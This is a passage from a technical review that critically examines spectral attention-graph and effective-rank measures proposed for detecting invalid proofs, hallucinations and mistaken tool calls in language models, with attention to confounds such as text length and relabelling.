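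At every layer, Noël calculated λ₂ and three measures that combine the attention graph with the token representations. The three measures use the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, each of which assigns a number to every token. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly linked tokens, and those with large eigenvalues assign different numbers to them. Any set of token representations is a combination of these eigenvectors.

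- The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the representations' total squared size that lies in the half of the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.
- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the squared size is spread over all the patterns.
- Smoothness is close to 1 when strongly linked tokens have similar representations.

All three can change while the attention graph stays the same, so a detector that works with them is not evidence of fragmentation.

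Valid proofs generally had a lower HFER and a higher λ₂ than invalid ones. Noël measures the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The best measure for each model had a d between 2.1 and 3.3. If the groups are bell-shaped and equal in size, a single threshold can classify about 93% of cases correctly when d is 3 and about 69% when d is 1.

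| Model | Best accuracy, threshold fitted to all proofs | Nested cross-validation | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.6% (HFER, layer 11) | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 94.9% (HFER, layer 11) | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% (HFER, layer 30) | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.9% (HFER, layer 26) | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93.4% (smoothness, layer 25) | 84.8% | 75.8% |
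| Mistral-7B | 85.9% (smoothness, layer 26) | 83.9% | 73.6% |

In nested cross-validation, Noël chose the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, rotating through the parts. This procedure mostly selected HFER and never λ₂. Thresholds did not transfer between models. The threshold fitted to Llama-3.1-8B was right only 49 to 52% of the time on three other models.

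Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1 by definition, but Noël reports averages as high as 1.012 and as low as −0.144. The code must therefore calculate something other than the published formula.

### Labels that changed after the test

Noël inspected proofs that Lean had rejected but a detector had classified as valid, and often found that they were sound. Lean can reject a correct proof because it runs out of time or lacks a library. Noël therefore relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid and used the new labels for the main results.

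This favours the detector, because each relabelling turns one of its errors into a success. It also makes the labels depend on which model reads the proof. Of the same 454 proofs, 187 are labelled valid for Qwen2.5-7B and 205 for Phi-3.5-mini. Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and classed 7 as incomplete proofs containing an admission of failure. By Noël's own count, only about 65% were logically sound and failed on technical grounds.

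Relabelling could have a large effect on accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, an accuracy of 94.1% is 427 correct classifications. If these include all 39 relabelled proofs, only 388 classifications, or 85.5%, would match Lean's verdicts. That is close to the 85.9% from nested cross-validation, for which Noël does not specify the labels. Always answering "invalid" would score 66% against Lean's verdicts and 57% against the new labels.

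### What else differs between the proofs

The original labels match authorship exactly, so a program that only detected whether a person or a model wrote each proof would reproduce all of them. It would also match 89 to 93% of the revised labels, which would make it about as accurate as the graph measures are.

Some of the largest differences appear in the first layer, which Noël numbers 0. In Llama-3.2-1B, λ₂ there averages 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones, a d of 3.02. But the model has not yet combined information across tokens when it computes this layer's attention, so the attention between two tokens depends only on which tokens they are and their positions. A difference in this layer must therefore come from the vocabulary, layout or length of the proofs, and can hardly reflect whether the model followed the argument.

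Noël tried to rule out authorship in two ways. The first test compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 model-written proofs that contained real errors. Only λ₂ separated the groups (d = 1.30). But the relabelled proofs were in the sample because a graph measure had already classified them as valid, so the test is partly circular.

In the second and better test, Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, λ₂ averaged 0.530 for the damaged proofs and 0.547 for the intact ones (d = 0.90). With equal numbers of damaged and intact proofs, a single threshold would classify about 67% correctly. This is evidence that λ₂ responds to the content of a proof, though deleting steps also makes a proof shorter.

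The separation weakens as proofs get longer. In Llama-3.1-8B, d was 6.69 for single-step proofs and 1.31 for those with seven or more steps, the largest group. Accuracy stayed between 91 and 98% across five groups of different text length, but Noël does not give the number of valid and invalid proofs in each group. If nearly all the shortest proofs were valid, for example, high accuracy in that group would be little evidence that the test detects invalid proofs.

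Noël also used HFER to choose among 16 attempts at each problem. The chosen proof was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% when ranking by the probability the model gave the text and 22.4% when choosing at random. Combining HFER with probability raised this to 37.1%. But probability had a higher AUROC than HFER, at 0.979 against 0.962. According to the abstract, HFER reaches 98% of a supervised detector's AUROC without any labels, but that result used 50 labelled proofs. Without labels, the AUROC was 0.923, or 94% of the supervised detector's.

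### Informal mathematics

Noël also tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, written in ordinary language. The best measure was λ₂ at layer 14, with d = 0.78. Noël's explanation is that errors in formal proofs are local and disturb neighbouring tokens, which HFER detects. An informal argument can stay fluent while losing its connection to the premises, which would lower λ₂.

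This result is the closest to the fragmentation hypothesis, but λ₂ was 77.1% accurate, against 76.6% for always choosing the more common label, a difference of one solution in 227. The margin was larger on a balanced subset of 106 solutions, where λ₂ reached 68.4%, against 50% for guessing. Noël does not describe a separate test set for either figure, so the choice of layer may have inflated both.

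The contrast with formal proofs is also less clear than Noël suggests. In the same model, λ₂ already had the largest d of any measure on the formal proofs, in the first layer.

### Mistaken tool calls

Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling external tools, such as a calendar or a payment system. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) uses the same four measures to detect tool calls with invented function names, wrong parameters or an invalid structure. Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each made 1,000 calls on general tasks, and 20 to 22% of each model's calls were wrong. Llama was wrong on 61.3% of 1,000 finance tasks.

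In the headline result, a test of smoothness at a single layer caught 213 of Llama's 217 mistakes on general tasks. But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were wrong, so it flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging 90% of the calls at random would catch about 90% of the mistakes. The table includes the two rules that use λ₂ alone.

| Task and measure | Mistakes caught | Flagged calls that were wrong | All calls that were wrong | Calls flagged |
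|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general: smoothness, layer 26 | 98.2% | 23.6% | 21.7% | about 900 |
| Mistral, general: entropy, layer 3 | 94.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | about 890 |
| Llama, general: λ₂, layers 0 and 1 | 94.5% | 35.4% | 21.7% | about 580 |
| Llama, finance: λ₂, layers 28 and 30 | 89.7% | 69.4% | 61.3% | about 790 |
| Llama, finance: λ₂, entropy and HFER, one layer each | 86.1% | 81.0% | 61.3% | about 650 |

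On general tasks, λ₂ was more useful than the headline measure because it caught nearly as many mistakes with far fewer false alarms. However, half of the λ₂ rule again comes from the first layer, so the rule may reflect the wording of the calls. On finance tasks, the best single layer for λ₂ had an AUROC of 0.696.

Noël also combined up to five measures and reached AUROCs of 0.875 for Qwen, 0.900 for Mistral and 0.845 for Llama on general tasks. Llama has 32 layers with four measures each, so there are about 265 million possible sets of five. Noël does not report testing the chosen sets on new calls. Noël says the thresholds come from 50 to 100 held-out calls, but the results include every mistake among the 1,000 calls, so the calibration calls must either have come from elsewhere or have also been part of the test.

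Perplexity is the main baseline, with AUROCs of 0.79 for Mistral, 0.71 for Llama and 0.28 for Qwen on general tasks. Qwen's AUROC becomes 0.72 if low perplexity, rather than high, is treated as the sign of a mistake. Noël allowed the graph measures to work in either direction but did not do the same for perplexity, and concludes that perplexity cannot detect Qwen's mistakes. With Qwen's direction reversed, the sets of five beat perplexity by 0.11 to 0.16, but these margins don't account for how Noël selected the sets.

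### Classifiers that use many eigenvalues

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) presents LapEigvals, a method that trains a classifier on many Laplacian eigenvalues to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Even a very accurate classifier of this kind would be weaker evidence for the fragmentation hypothesis than a simple threshold on λ₂.

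According to the hypothesis, λ₂ should be low when the model is wrong. But a classifier trained on labelled answers can use any eigenvalue, whether high or low values accompany wrong answers, and the other eigenvalues depend on much besides fragmentation. The sum of the unnormalised Laplacian's eigenvalues equals the total weight of the tokens' links to one another, so it falls when tokens attend more to themselves. The largest eigenvalue exceeds the largest degree, so it rises with a strong attention sink.

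In the earlier example of four tokens in two pairs, each token gives 0.01 of its attention to each token of the other pair. If it gives 0.49 to its partner and the rest to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1 and 1. If it gives only 0.20 to its partner, they are 0, 0.04, 0.42 and 0.42. The two graphs have the same λ₂, but a classifier could separate them perfectly using the two larger eigenvalues. If the second pattern were more common in wrong answers, the classifier would detect errors even though fragmentation had nothing to do with them. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with and without λ₂ would show how much λ₂ adds.

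### Effective rank across several answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, applied effective rank to a different set of vectors. They had a model answer each question ten times with some randomness, took the middle-layer representation of each answer's last token, and calculated the effective rank of the ten vectors. If the answers agree, the vectors should be similar and the effective rank low. They took a high effective rank as a sign of hallucination, whereas the collapse hypothesis links failure to a low one.

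The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (reading comprehension) and BioASQ (biomedicine). An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Eigenscore (another measure of spread among the vectors) | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
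| Entropy of the answers grouped by meaning | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.775 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank has the best average for every model, but by only 0.002 to 0.003. Most of its success comes from comparing several answers, which the next two methods also do. Its result is less exposed to overfitting than those of the graph detectors, because AUROC needs no threshold and Wang and colleagues chose the middle layer based on earlier research. Using the last layer instead made almost no difference in Llama-2 7B.

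They interpret the effective rank as the number of distinct meanings among the answers, which is too literal. Ten vectors of equal length with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.9 have an effective rank of 5.8, even if all ten answers mean the same thing. Ranking questions by effective rank can still be useful when the count is wrong.

The method also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. This may partly explain why it works poorly when the model samples answers with little randomness. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1.0 to 0.1 reduced the best version's average AUROC for Mistral to 0.677. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 also reduced it, to 0.644.

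Wang and colleagues first tried to detect hallucinations from a single answer by calculating the effective rank of representations from three consecutive layers and averaging over the layers. In Llama-2 7B the average was about 1.9 for nearly every answer, and the AUROC was only about 0.57. The test compares layers instead of tokens, so it does not rule out a useful signal in the spread of token representations within one answer.

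### Spectral collapse in long reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did measure the spread of tokens within an answer in *Student Guides Teacher*. They propose that when a model is stuck on a mistaken line of reasoning, its token representations concentrate in a few directions ("spectral collapse"), and sampling again only rewords the same mistake.

In the first study, researchers moved a 64-token window along each chain of reasoning and calculated the effective rank of the covariance matrix of the final representations in the window. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank declined over the course of long, wrong solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. The researchers contrast the values with the model's 2,560 dimensions, but 64 centred vectors can never have an effective rank above 63. The study included only wrong solutions longer than 4,000 tokens, so it could not show whether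 the effective rank also declines in correct ones.

A second study on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, made that comparison. It measured how much the effective rank fell from the first 500 tokens to the last 500.

| Solutions | Average fall, correct | Average fall, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 4.8% | 19.7% |
| Over 5,000 tokens | 13.1% | 27.0% |

At both lengths, effective rank falls about 14 or 15 percentage points more in wrong solutions than in correct ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that low effective rank accompanies wrong reasoning. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many solutions are in each group or how much they vary, so the groups could overlap heavily. They also don't test effective rank as a detector of wrong answers.

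Other differences could produce the same pattern. Wrong solutions probably come more often from hard problems, and a model that repeats itself will produce similar vectors whatever the cause of its error. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem, so they could compare correct and wrong solutions to the same problem.

They also tried to help Qwen3-4B recover from its mistakes. They cut off a failed solution at three points and had a weaker model, Gemma-3-4B, propose eight short continuations at each point. They inserted the one whose representation lay furthest outside the main directions of Qwen3-4B's own likely continuations, and Qwen3-4B continued from there. The reported percentages for AIME 2025 correspond to 17 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed at first. With 16 attempts, it solved 12 of them, compared with 6 through ordinary repeated sampling.

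Inserting a randomly chosen continuation from the weaker model solved 10. Most of the gain came from adding another model's text, and choosing it by direction accounted for only two problems. The researchers do not report whether the effective rank rose after the insertion, and they used the known answers, not the effective rank, to decide which solutions needed help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether low rank caused the failures.

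### The direction of the effect

The table compares the direction of the effect across these tests.

| Measurement | Value when the output is wrong |
|---|---|
| λ₂ of a formal proof | lower |
| λ₂ of a tool call | lower according to Noël, but the results give only the size of the difference |
| Effective rank across ten answers | higher |
| Effective rank across three layers of one answer | almost no difference |
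| Effective rank within a chain of reasoning | falls more from start to end |

The two main results for effective rank can both be true, because one concerns the tokens within an answer and the other concerns differences between answers. But their explanations conflict: *Revisiting Hallucination Detection* relies on a failing model giving different wrong answers when it tries again, whereas *Student Guides Teacher* implies that it repeats one mistake. Factual questions and hard mathematics may differ in this way. If so, a detector that looks for differences between answers would miss the cases in which a model repeats a mistake most consistently.

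Noël's other measures also change direction. Spectral entropy was generally higher for valid proofs, but Noël describes it as higher for mistaken tool calls. Even within Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 and higher entropy at layer 27. Someone using this measure would need labelled examples to find out whether high or low entropy suggests an error.

The number sequences that Bao and colleagues studied show that whether errors come with lower or higher λ₂ can depend on what is compared. Llama-3.2-3B predicted the next number less accurately in the chaotic sequences, which had the lower λ₂ at longer context lengths. This fits the idea that low λ₂ accompanies errors, but chaotic sequences are harder for any method to predict.

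Between different kinds of input, a lower λ₂ went with worse predictions. But as the chaotic sequences got longer, λ₂ declined while the predictions generally improved. A detector with a fixed threshold could therefore flag an error when the input is only longer or more complex.

Bao and colleagues also found similar broad trends by measuring how unevenly each token distributes its attention, which is much simpler and needs no graph. Noël's detection tests do not include a baseline of this kind, so they cannot show whether λ₂ adds anything to the simpler measure.

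## Tests of the measures themselves

Even when a model has not failed, the Fiedler value (λ₂) can fall a hundredfold just because a text is longer, and one token can pull the effective rank almost down to 1.

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) report the most thorough test of the graph measures in *Self-Attention as Transport*. They ran correct and false answers from three benchmarks through GPT-2, BERT, Pythia-160M and Flan-T5, which has separate parts for reading a question and writing an answer. Two of the benchmarks, HaluEval and TruthfulQA, contain general questions, and the third, MedHallu, contains medical ones. The models read the benchmarks' answers and did not write their own, so the results show how attention differs between true and false text, not what happens inside a model while it makes a mistake.

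### Longer texts, different values

If each token attends only to the one before it, the symmetrised graph is a path with links of weight ½, and its Fiedler value for n tokens is λ₂ = 1 − cos(π/n). The table compares this pattern with two others, using the unnormalised Laplacian.

| Attention pattern | λ₂, 10 tokens | λ₂, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to the previous one | 0.049 | 0.0005 |
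| Each token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every token attends only to the first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fall in λ₂ in the first row reflects the greater distance information has to travel in the long text. Information moves one token per layer, so it needs 9 layers to cross the short text and 99 to cross the long one. But λ₂ would fall by the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong.

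The effect of length on λ₂ depends on the pattern, so no single formula can correct for it. In GPT-2, Dahlem and colleagues found that λ₂ rose with text length (correlation 0.78), the opposite of the trend in the first row. Dividing λ₂ by the square root of the length over-corrected, and the correlation became −0.61. Bao and colleagues found that λ₂ fell with length for some kinds of number sequence and rose for others.

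False answers often differ in length from correct ones. In samples of 300 answers from each benchmark, length alone detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. False answers were longer on HaluEval and somewhat shorter on the other two. Any measure that changes with length can therefore look like an error detector on HaluEval.

The problem extends beyond graph measures. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated methods. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the method that labels answers as correct is biased by length, a detector with the same bias will agree with the labels for the wrong reason. This shifts the AUROC systematically,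 so collecting more answers doesn't help. Labels based on how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, like those in the test of effective rank across ten answers, may well have this bias.

### The Fiedler value of the query–key graph

Dahlem and colleagues mostly use a quantity related to λ₂. In their graph, each token appears twice, once as a query that attends to other tokens and once as a key that other tokens attend to. The attention weight A_ij links query i to key j, so they don't need to average the matrix with its transpose.

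They then divide each weight by the square root of the total attention that key j receives. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix M is always 1. Each singular value σ of M gives two eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, 1 − σ and 1 + σ. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore 0, and the second-smallest, 1 − σ₂, is the Fiedler value of the query–key graph, where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value of M.

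1 − σ₂ is similar to the Fiedler value, λ₂, but not interchangeable with it. In the earlier star example, when every token after the first gives half of its attention to the first and half to itself, 1 − σ₂ is 0.29. For the ordinary token graph, λ₂ is 0.25 without normalisation and 0.33 with it.

Their other main measure is conductance, another name for the Cheeger constant. Finding the weakest split of a large graph exactly takes too long, so they order the nodes by the second singular vectors of M and test only the splits that cut this order in two. In Pythia-160M, this estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with σ₂, so the two measures gave almost the same information about connectivity.

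### What survives length control

To remove the effect of length, Dahlem and colleagues compare only answers of similar length:

1. They sort the answers by length into bins of equal size. They use the smallest number of bins for which the measure is nearly uncorrelated with length inside every bin, provided each bin has at least 25 pairs of one correct and one false answer.
2. Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the measure from length, and keep only the difference between the measure and the line.
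3. They calculate the AUROC in each bin and average the results, giving more weight to bins with more pairs.

Length itself then has an AUROC of about 0.50, by design. The AUROC of the other measures fell by up to 0.28. It fell by about 0.09 for measures based on token representations and hardly changed for the entropy of the model's predictions.

The table shows the best of three graph measures after length control: the conductance of the best-connected quarter of the heads, the conductance of the worst-connected quarter, and the variability of σ₂.

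| Model | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5, attention from the answer to the question | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Flan-T5, attention within the answer | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The abstract gives a range of 0.62 to 0.84, which matches the three measures for Pythia-160M on HaluEval. The range across all models and benchmarks is 0.53 to 0.84. At least one of four competing detectors did better than the best graph measure in 10 of the 15 combinations.

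Even so, something other than length distinguishes true from false answers, at least on HaluEval. The result also holds for newer models, with two of the measures scoring between 0.66 and 0.79 on the same benchmark in SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. But the best score in the table, 0.84, is for the variability of σ₂, so it does not show that false answers have low connectivity.

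HaluEval is also the hardest benchmark to correct for length. Its false answers are usually longer than its correct ones, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.96, so the corrected score depends heavily on the few false and correct answers of similar length.

For all these scores, Dahlem and colleagues used the correct labels to decide which end of a measure's scale to treat as suspicious, separately for each model and benchmark. If a measure had an AUROC of 0.3, they reported 0.7. The scores therefore show how strongly a measure is related to errors, but not how well it would work without labels. A user who guessed the wrong direction would get an AUROC of 0.16 instead of 0.84. The researchers estimate that 50 to 100 labelled examples are enough to set the direction.

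### Attention without direction

These measures don't capture the direction in which information flows between tokens, as an example with two tokens shows. Suppose the first token attends only to itself, and the second divides its attention equally between the two. The rows of M are then (0.82, 0) and (0.41, 0.71), where the 0.41 represents the second token reading from the first. Transposing M gives the rows (0.82, 0.41) and (0, 0.71), so the first token now reads from the second. Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0.58, so 1 − σ₂ is 0.42 for both.

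Dahlem and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, and symmetrising either one by averaging it with its transpose gives the same matrix. Any measure calculated only from the singular values or from the symmetrised matrix is therefore the same for both directions. This includes λ₂, conductance and the LapEigvals classifier, however many eigenvalues the classifier uses.

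This objection is weaker for GPT-style models, because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the reversed pattern cannot occur. The original attention weights can be recovered from the symmetrised matrix by doubling every entry below the diagonal.

The reply doesn't fully rescue λ₂, because eigenvalues ignore the order of the tokens. Take ten tokens and two patterns that a causal mask allows:

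- Each token after the first gives 0.1 of its attention to the first token and the rest to itself.
- The last token gives 0.1 of its attention to each of the ten tokens, and all the others attend only to themselves.

Both graphs are stars with nine links of weight 0.05, so both have an unnormalised λ₂ of 0.05. However, the last token receives information from only one other token in the first pattern and from all nine in the second. A model predicts the next token from the last token's representation, so this difference could determine whether the model has the information it needs.

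Dahlem and colleagues propose a measure, G, which is the size of the part of M that changes sign under transposition, divided by the size of M. In a causal model, G is zero only if every token attends only to itself. Adding G to the three graph measures raised the length-controlled AUROC by an average of only 0.012. The AUROC clearly improved in 5 of the 15 combinations and clearly fell in one.

The older measures seem to miss little on these benchmarks, but the small gain from G doesn't settle how much the direction of attention would add. As the researchers acknowledge, G is also the same for a matrix and its transpose, so it measures how one-sided the attention is but not its direction.

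### Errors at both ends of the scale

Noël proposes, as a general law, that valid output requires a connected attention graph. If so, false answers should have low connectivity on every benchmark. Dahlem and colleagues sorted the answers into thirds by conductance and found this only on HaluEval, where an average of 47.5% of the false answers were in the lowest third. On MedHallu, 45.1% were in the highest third, and on TruthfulQA they were spread evenly.

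The researchers suggest that attention can fail either by being too narrow and missing relevant context, or by being too diffuse and diluting it. If they are right, only a middle value of λ₂ is healthy, and a test for low λ₂ would miss every error caused by diffuse attention.

Length could also explain the reversal. False answers are longer than correct ones on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu. If conductance falls with length, as it does when tokens attend only to their neighbours, false answers would have low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu without any failure of attention. Before length control, conductance in Pythia-160M had an AUROC of 0.97 on HaluEval, close to the 0.96 for length alone.

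Dahlem and colleagues report that the reversal persists after they control for length. Their length-controlled scores can't confirm this, because they report only the larger of the two possible AUROCs, which hides the direction. They found the same direction across length bins in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Why one threshold cannot fit every head

The same paper calculates what conductance should be for two simple attention patterns. In the first, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. For a text of n tokens divided after token t, u is the sum 1/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 2) + … + 1/n.

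A later token i gives t/i of its attention to the first t tokens, so the total weight crossing the divide is t·u. The first t tokens also give out a total weight of t and receive t from one another, which brings the total for their side to t(2 + u). If this is the smaller side, the conductance of the split is

u / (2 + u).

For such a split, u is at least ½, so the conductance is at least 1/5. The same bound holds, by a separate argument, when the later side is smaller. In long texts, the lowest conductance approaches 0.36, for a split about a third of the way through.

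In the second pattern, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens, including itself. Wherever the text is split, at most w tokens after the split can attend to tokens before it, so conductance falls towards zero as the text gets longer. With a window of 10 tokens and a text of 1,000, splitting the text in the middle gives a conductance of at most 0.02.

Real heads fall both above and below the 1/5 limit. The table shows how often a head's weakest split by position was below 1/5, using up to 50 texts per benchmark.

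| Model | Share of heads below 1/5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18 to 19% |
| Pythia-160M | 45 to 63% |
| Flan-T5, attention within the answer | 80 to 82% |

Dahlem and colleagues treat the share of heads with a value below 1/5 as a trait of the architecture, perhaps related to how each model encodes position. Such a value is not a fault, and a threshold that flags few heads in GPT-2 would flag most heads in Flan-T5.

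The share also depends on which matrix is used to calculate it. An earlier version of the paper gave 36 to 42% for GPT-2. The figure halved when the researchers switched from the rescaled matrix M to the raw attention weights, for which they had proved the limit.

### Which tokens receive the attention

A graph-based measure is useful only if it captures something that simpler statistics do not. Dahlem and colleagues tested this with null models, which are randomised attention matrices that keep one chosen property of the original. For each answer, they calculated how many standard deviations its conductance was from the average for the randomised matrices.

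The first null model kept the entropy of the attention, so comparing against it should have removed the signal if conductance only reflected how concentrated each token's attention was. Instead, the AUROC on HaluEval rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in BERT and from 0.70 to 0.75 in GPT-2, and stayed above 0.9 in Pythia-160M and Flan-T5. Average attention entropy was almost useless by itself, with a Cohen's d of 0.04, compared with −2.6 for conductance. These results are strong evidence that graph measures capture more than entropy.

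These tests did not include the length control. Each randomised matrix has the same size as the original, which removes the average effect of length. But random variation may be smaller in larger matrices, so the same departure from the average could count for more in a longer answer.

The second null model kept each token's degree, the total attention it receives. Conductance then dropped to an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing. Most of its signal therefore comes from how much attention each token receives, which is a simple column sum of the attention matrix, and little comes from how the tokens are connected.

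The second singular value, σ₂, did better, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80, which suggests that it does reflect something about the connections. This is surprising because σ₂ and conductance agree closely in Pythia-160M, and it means that small differences between the two matter.

The paper also includes a theorem bounding how much unequal degrees can change σ₂, but the bound is too loose to help with causal attention. If each of 100 tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token receives total attention of 5.19 and the last receives 0.01. The theorem allows a change of up to 1.28 in this case, although σ₂ cannot exceed 1.

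### Too few tokens to measure the rank

Effective rank has its own problem with length. It can't exceed the number of tokens, and the number of tokens continues to affect it well below that limit. Suppose a model's token vectors are random and spread evenly over 1,000 directions. The true dimension is 1,000 by any measure, but random-matrix theory gives these approximate results for a sample:

| Tokens in the sample | Participation ratio | Effective rank from squared values |
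|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 607 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 951 |

A text of 100 tokens would appear to use less than a tenth of the available directions even without any collapse. The cause is the same chance variation that appeared in Balasubramanian's random baseline for keys.

Averaging effective rank over many small samples reduces random error, but the average still tends to be too low because each sample's value does. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calculates the effective rank of each batch of tokens and averages the results.

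*The Geometry of Saturation* (2026), a study of classification from few examples, derives the size of this bias. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/K for K samples, so doubling the sample roughly halves it. It also depends on all the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so two models with the same true effective rank can give different estimates from samples of the same size.

The participation ratio has the same weakness. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes the true participation ratio from the one researchers usually report, which they calculate from a sample covariance matrix. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adds that the error is largest where the true value is highest, so small samples hide differences between models. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue, a common way to stabilise calculations, causes the opposite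 error and makes the dimension look too high.

That paper's remedy is to split the texts into two halves and calculate the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves instead of within one sample. Chance variations in the two halves are unrelated, so they tend to cancel out.

### A few enormous values

Even with enough tokens, a few very large values can determine the result. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some entries in the token vectors are up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large entries occurred in only two of the vectors' coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

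These massive activations stay almost the same whatever the text. In Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the activations always appear at layer 5. They produce the very long vectors that bring the measured effective rank of middle layers close to 1. A drop in rank that occurs at the same layer for every input can't indicate that a particular answer is wrong.

The measured rank varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the directions needed to explain 50 to 90% of the variance. One or two were enough in the middle layers of models with large values there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose values reach about 8,000. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2 7B, whose largest values were only 30 to 40, needed hundreds at every depth.

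Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an almost complete collapse in Llama 3 8B, probably because they included the beginning-of-text token and the other study did not.

Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as indispensable to the models, but *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they also reduce the diversity of the representations. Once a massive activation has formed, its token's vector hardly changes from layer to layer or from text to text. Reducing this rigidity improved performance on several tasks. A low effective rank caused by one token may therefore indicate something worth improving, but this differs from the collapse hypothesis, in which the model loses information about all the other tokens.

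### Comparisons that hold length fixed

Comparing values within the same text can address many of these objections to both measures. A text has the same number of tokens at every layer and in every model with the same tokenizer, so length can't explain differences between those layers or models.

Comparing models partly protects Noël's result for English passives from the effect of sentence length. A passive sentence usually has two more words than the active version, and in the chain example, lengthening the sequence from 7 to 9 tokens lowers λ₂ from 0.099 to 0.060. But similar differences in length had almost no effect on λ₂ in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The much larger drop in λ₂ in Phi-3-mini must therefore involve something specific to that model, even if it does not harm the model's reading.

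The finding that effective rank falls more in wrong chains of reasoning is less secure, because the fall depends on the solution's length. *Student Guides Teacher* compared samples of equal size, but among correct solutions the average fall was nearly three times as large in the longer group. If wrong solutions were also longer within each group, length could account for part of the difference.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) provides the broadest comparison between layers. Eliasof gave 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families questions from 12 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and calculated the effective rank of the centred token vectors in each prompt. In every model, the rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose again. Untrained Pythia models did not have this minimum.

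Eliasof tested what the low-rank stage does by keeping only the strongest quarter or half of the directions at the layer with the lowest rank. This disrupted the later relations between the answer options more than doing the same three layers earlier or later. Changing one option's representation around that stage could also change which option the model preferred.

These results support the view that effective rank measures something real in the model. They also make it harder to treat a low value as a warning, because the low-rank stage seems to be part of how working models choose an answer. A massive activation could account for some of the drop in rank, because the main measure does not scale the token vectors to equal length.
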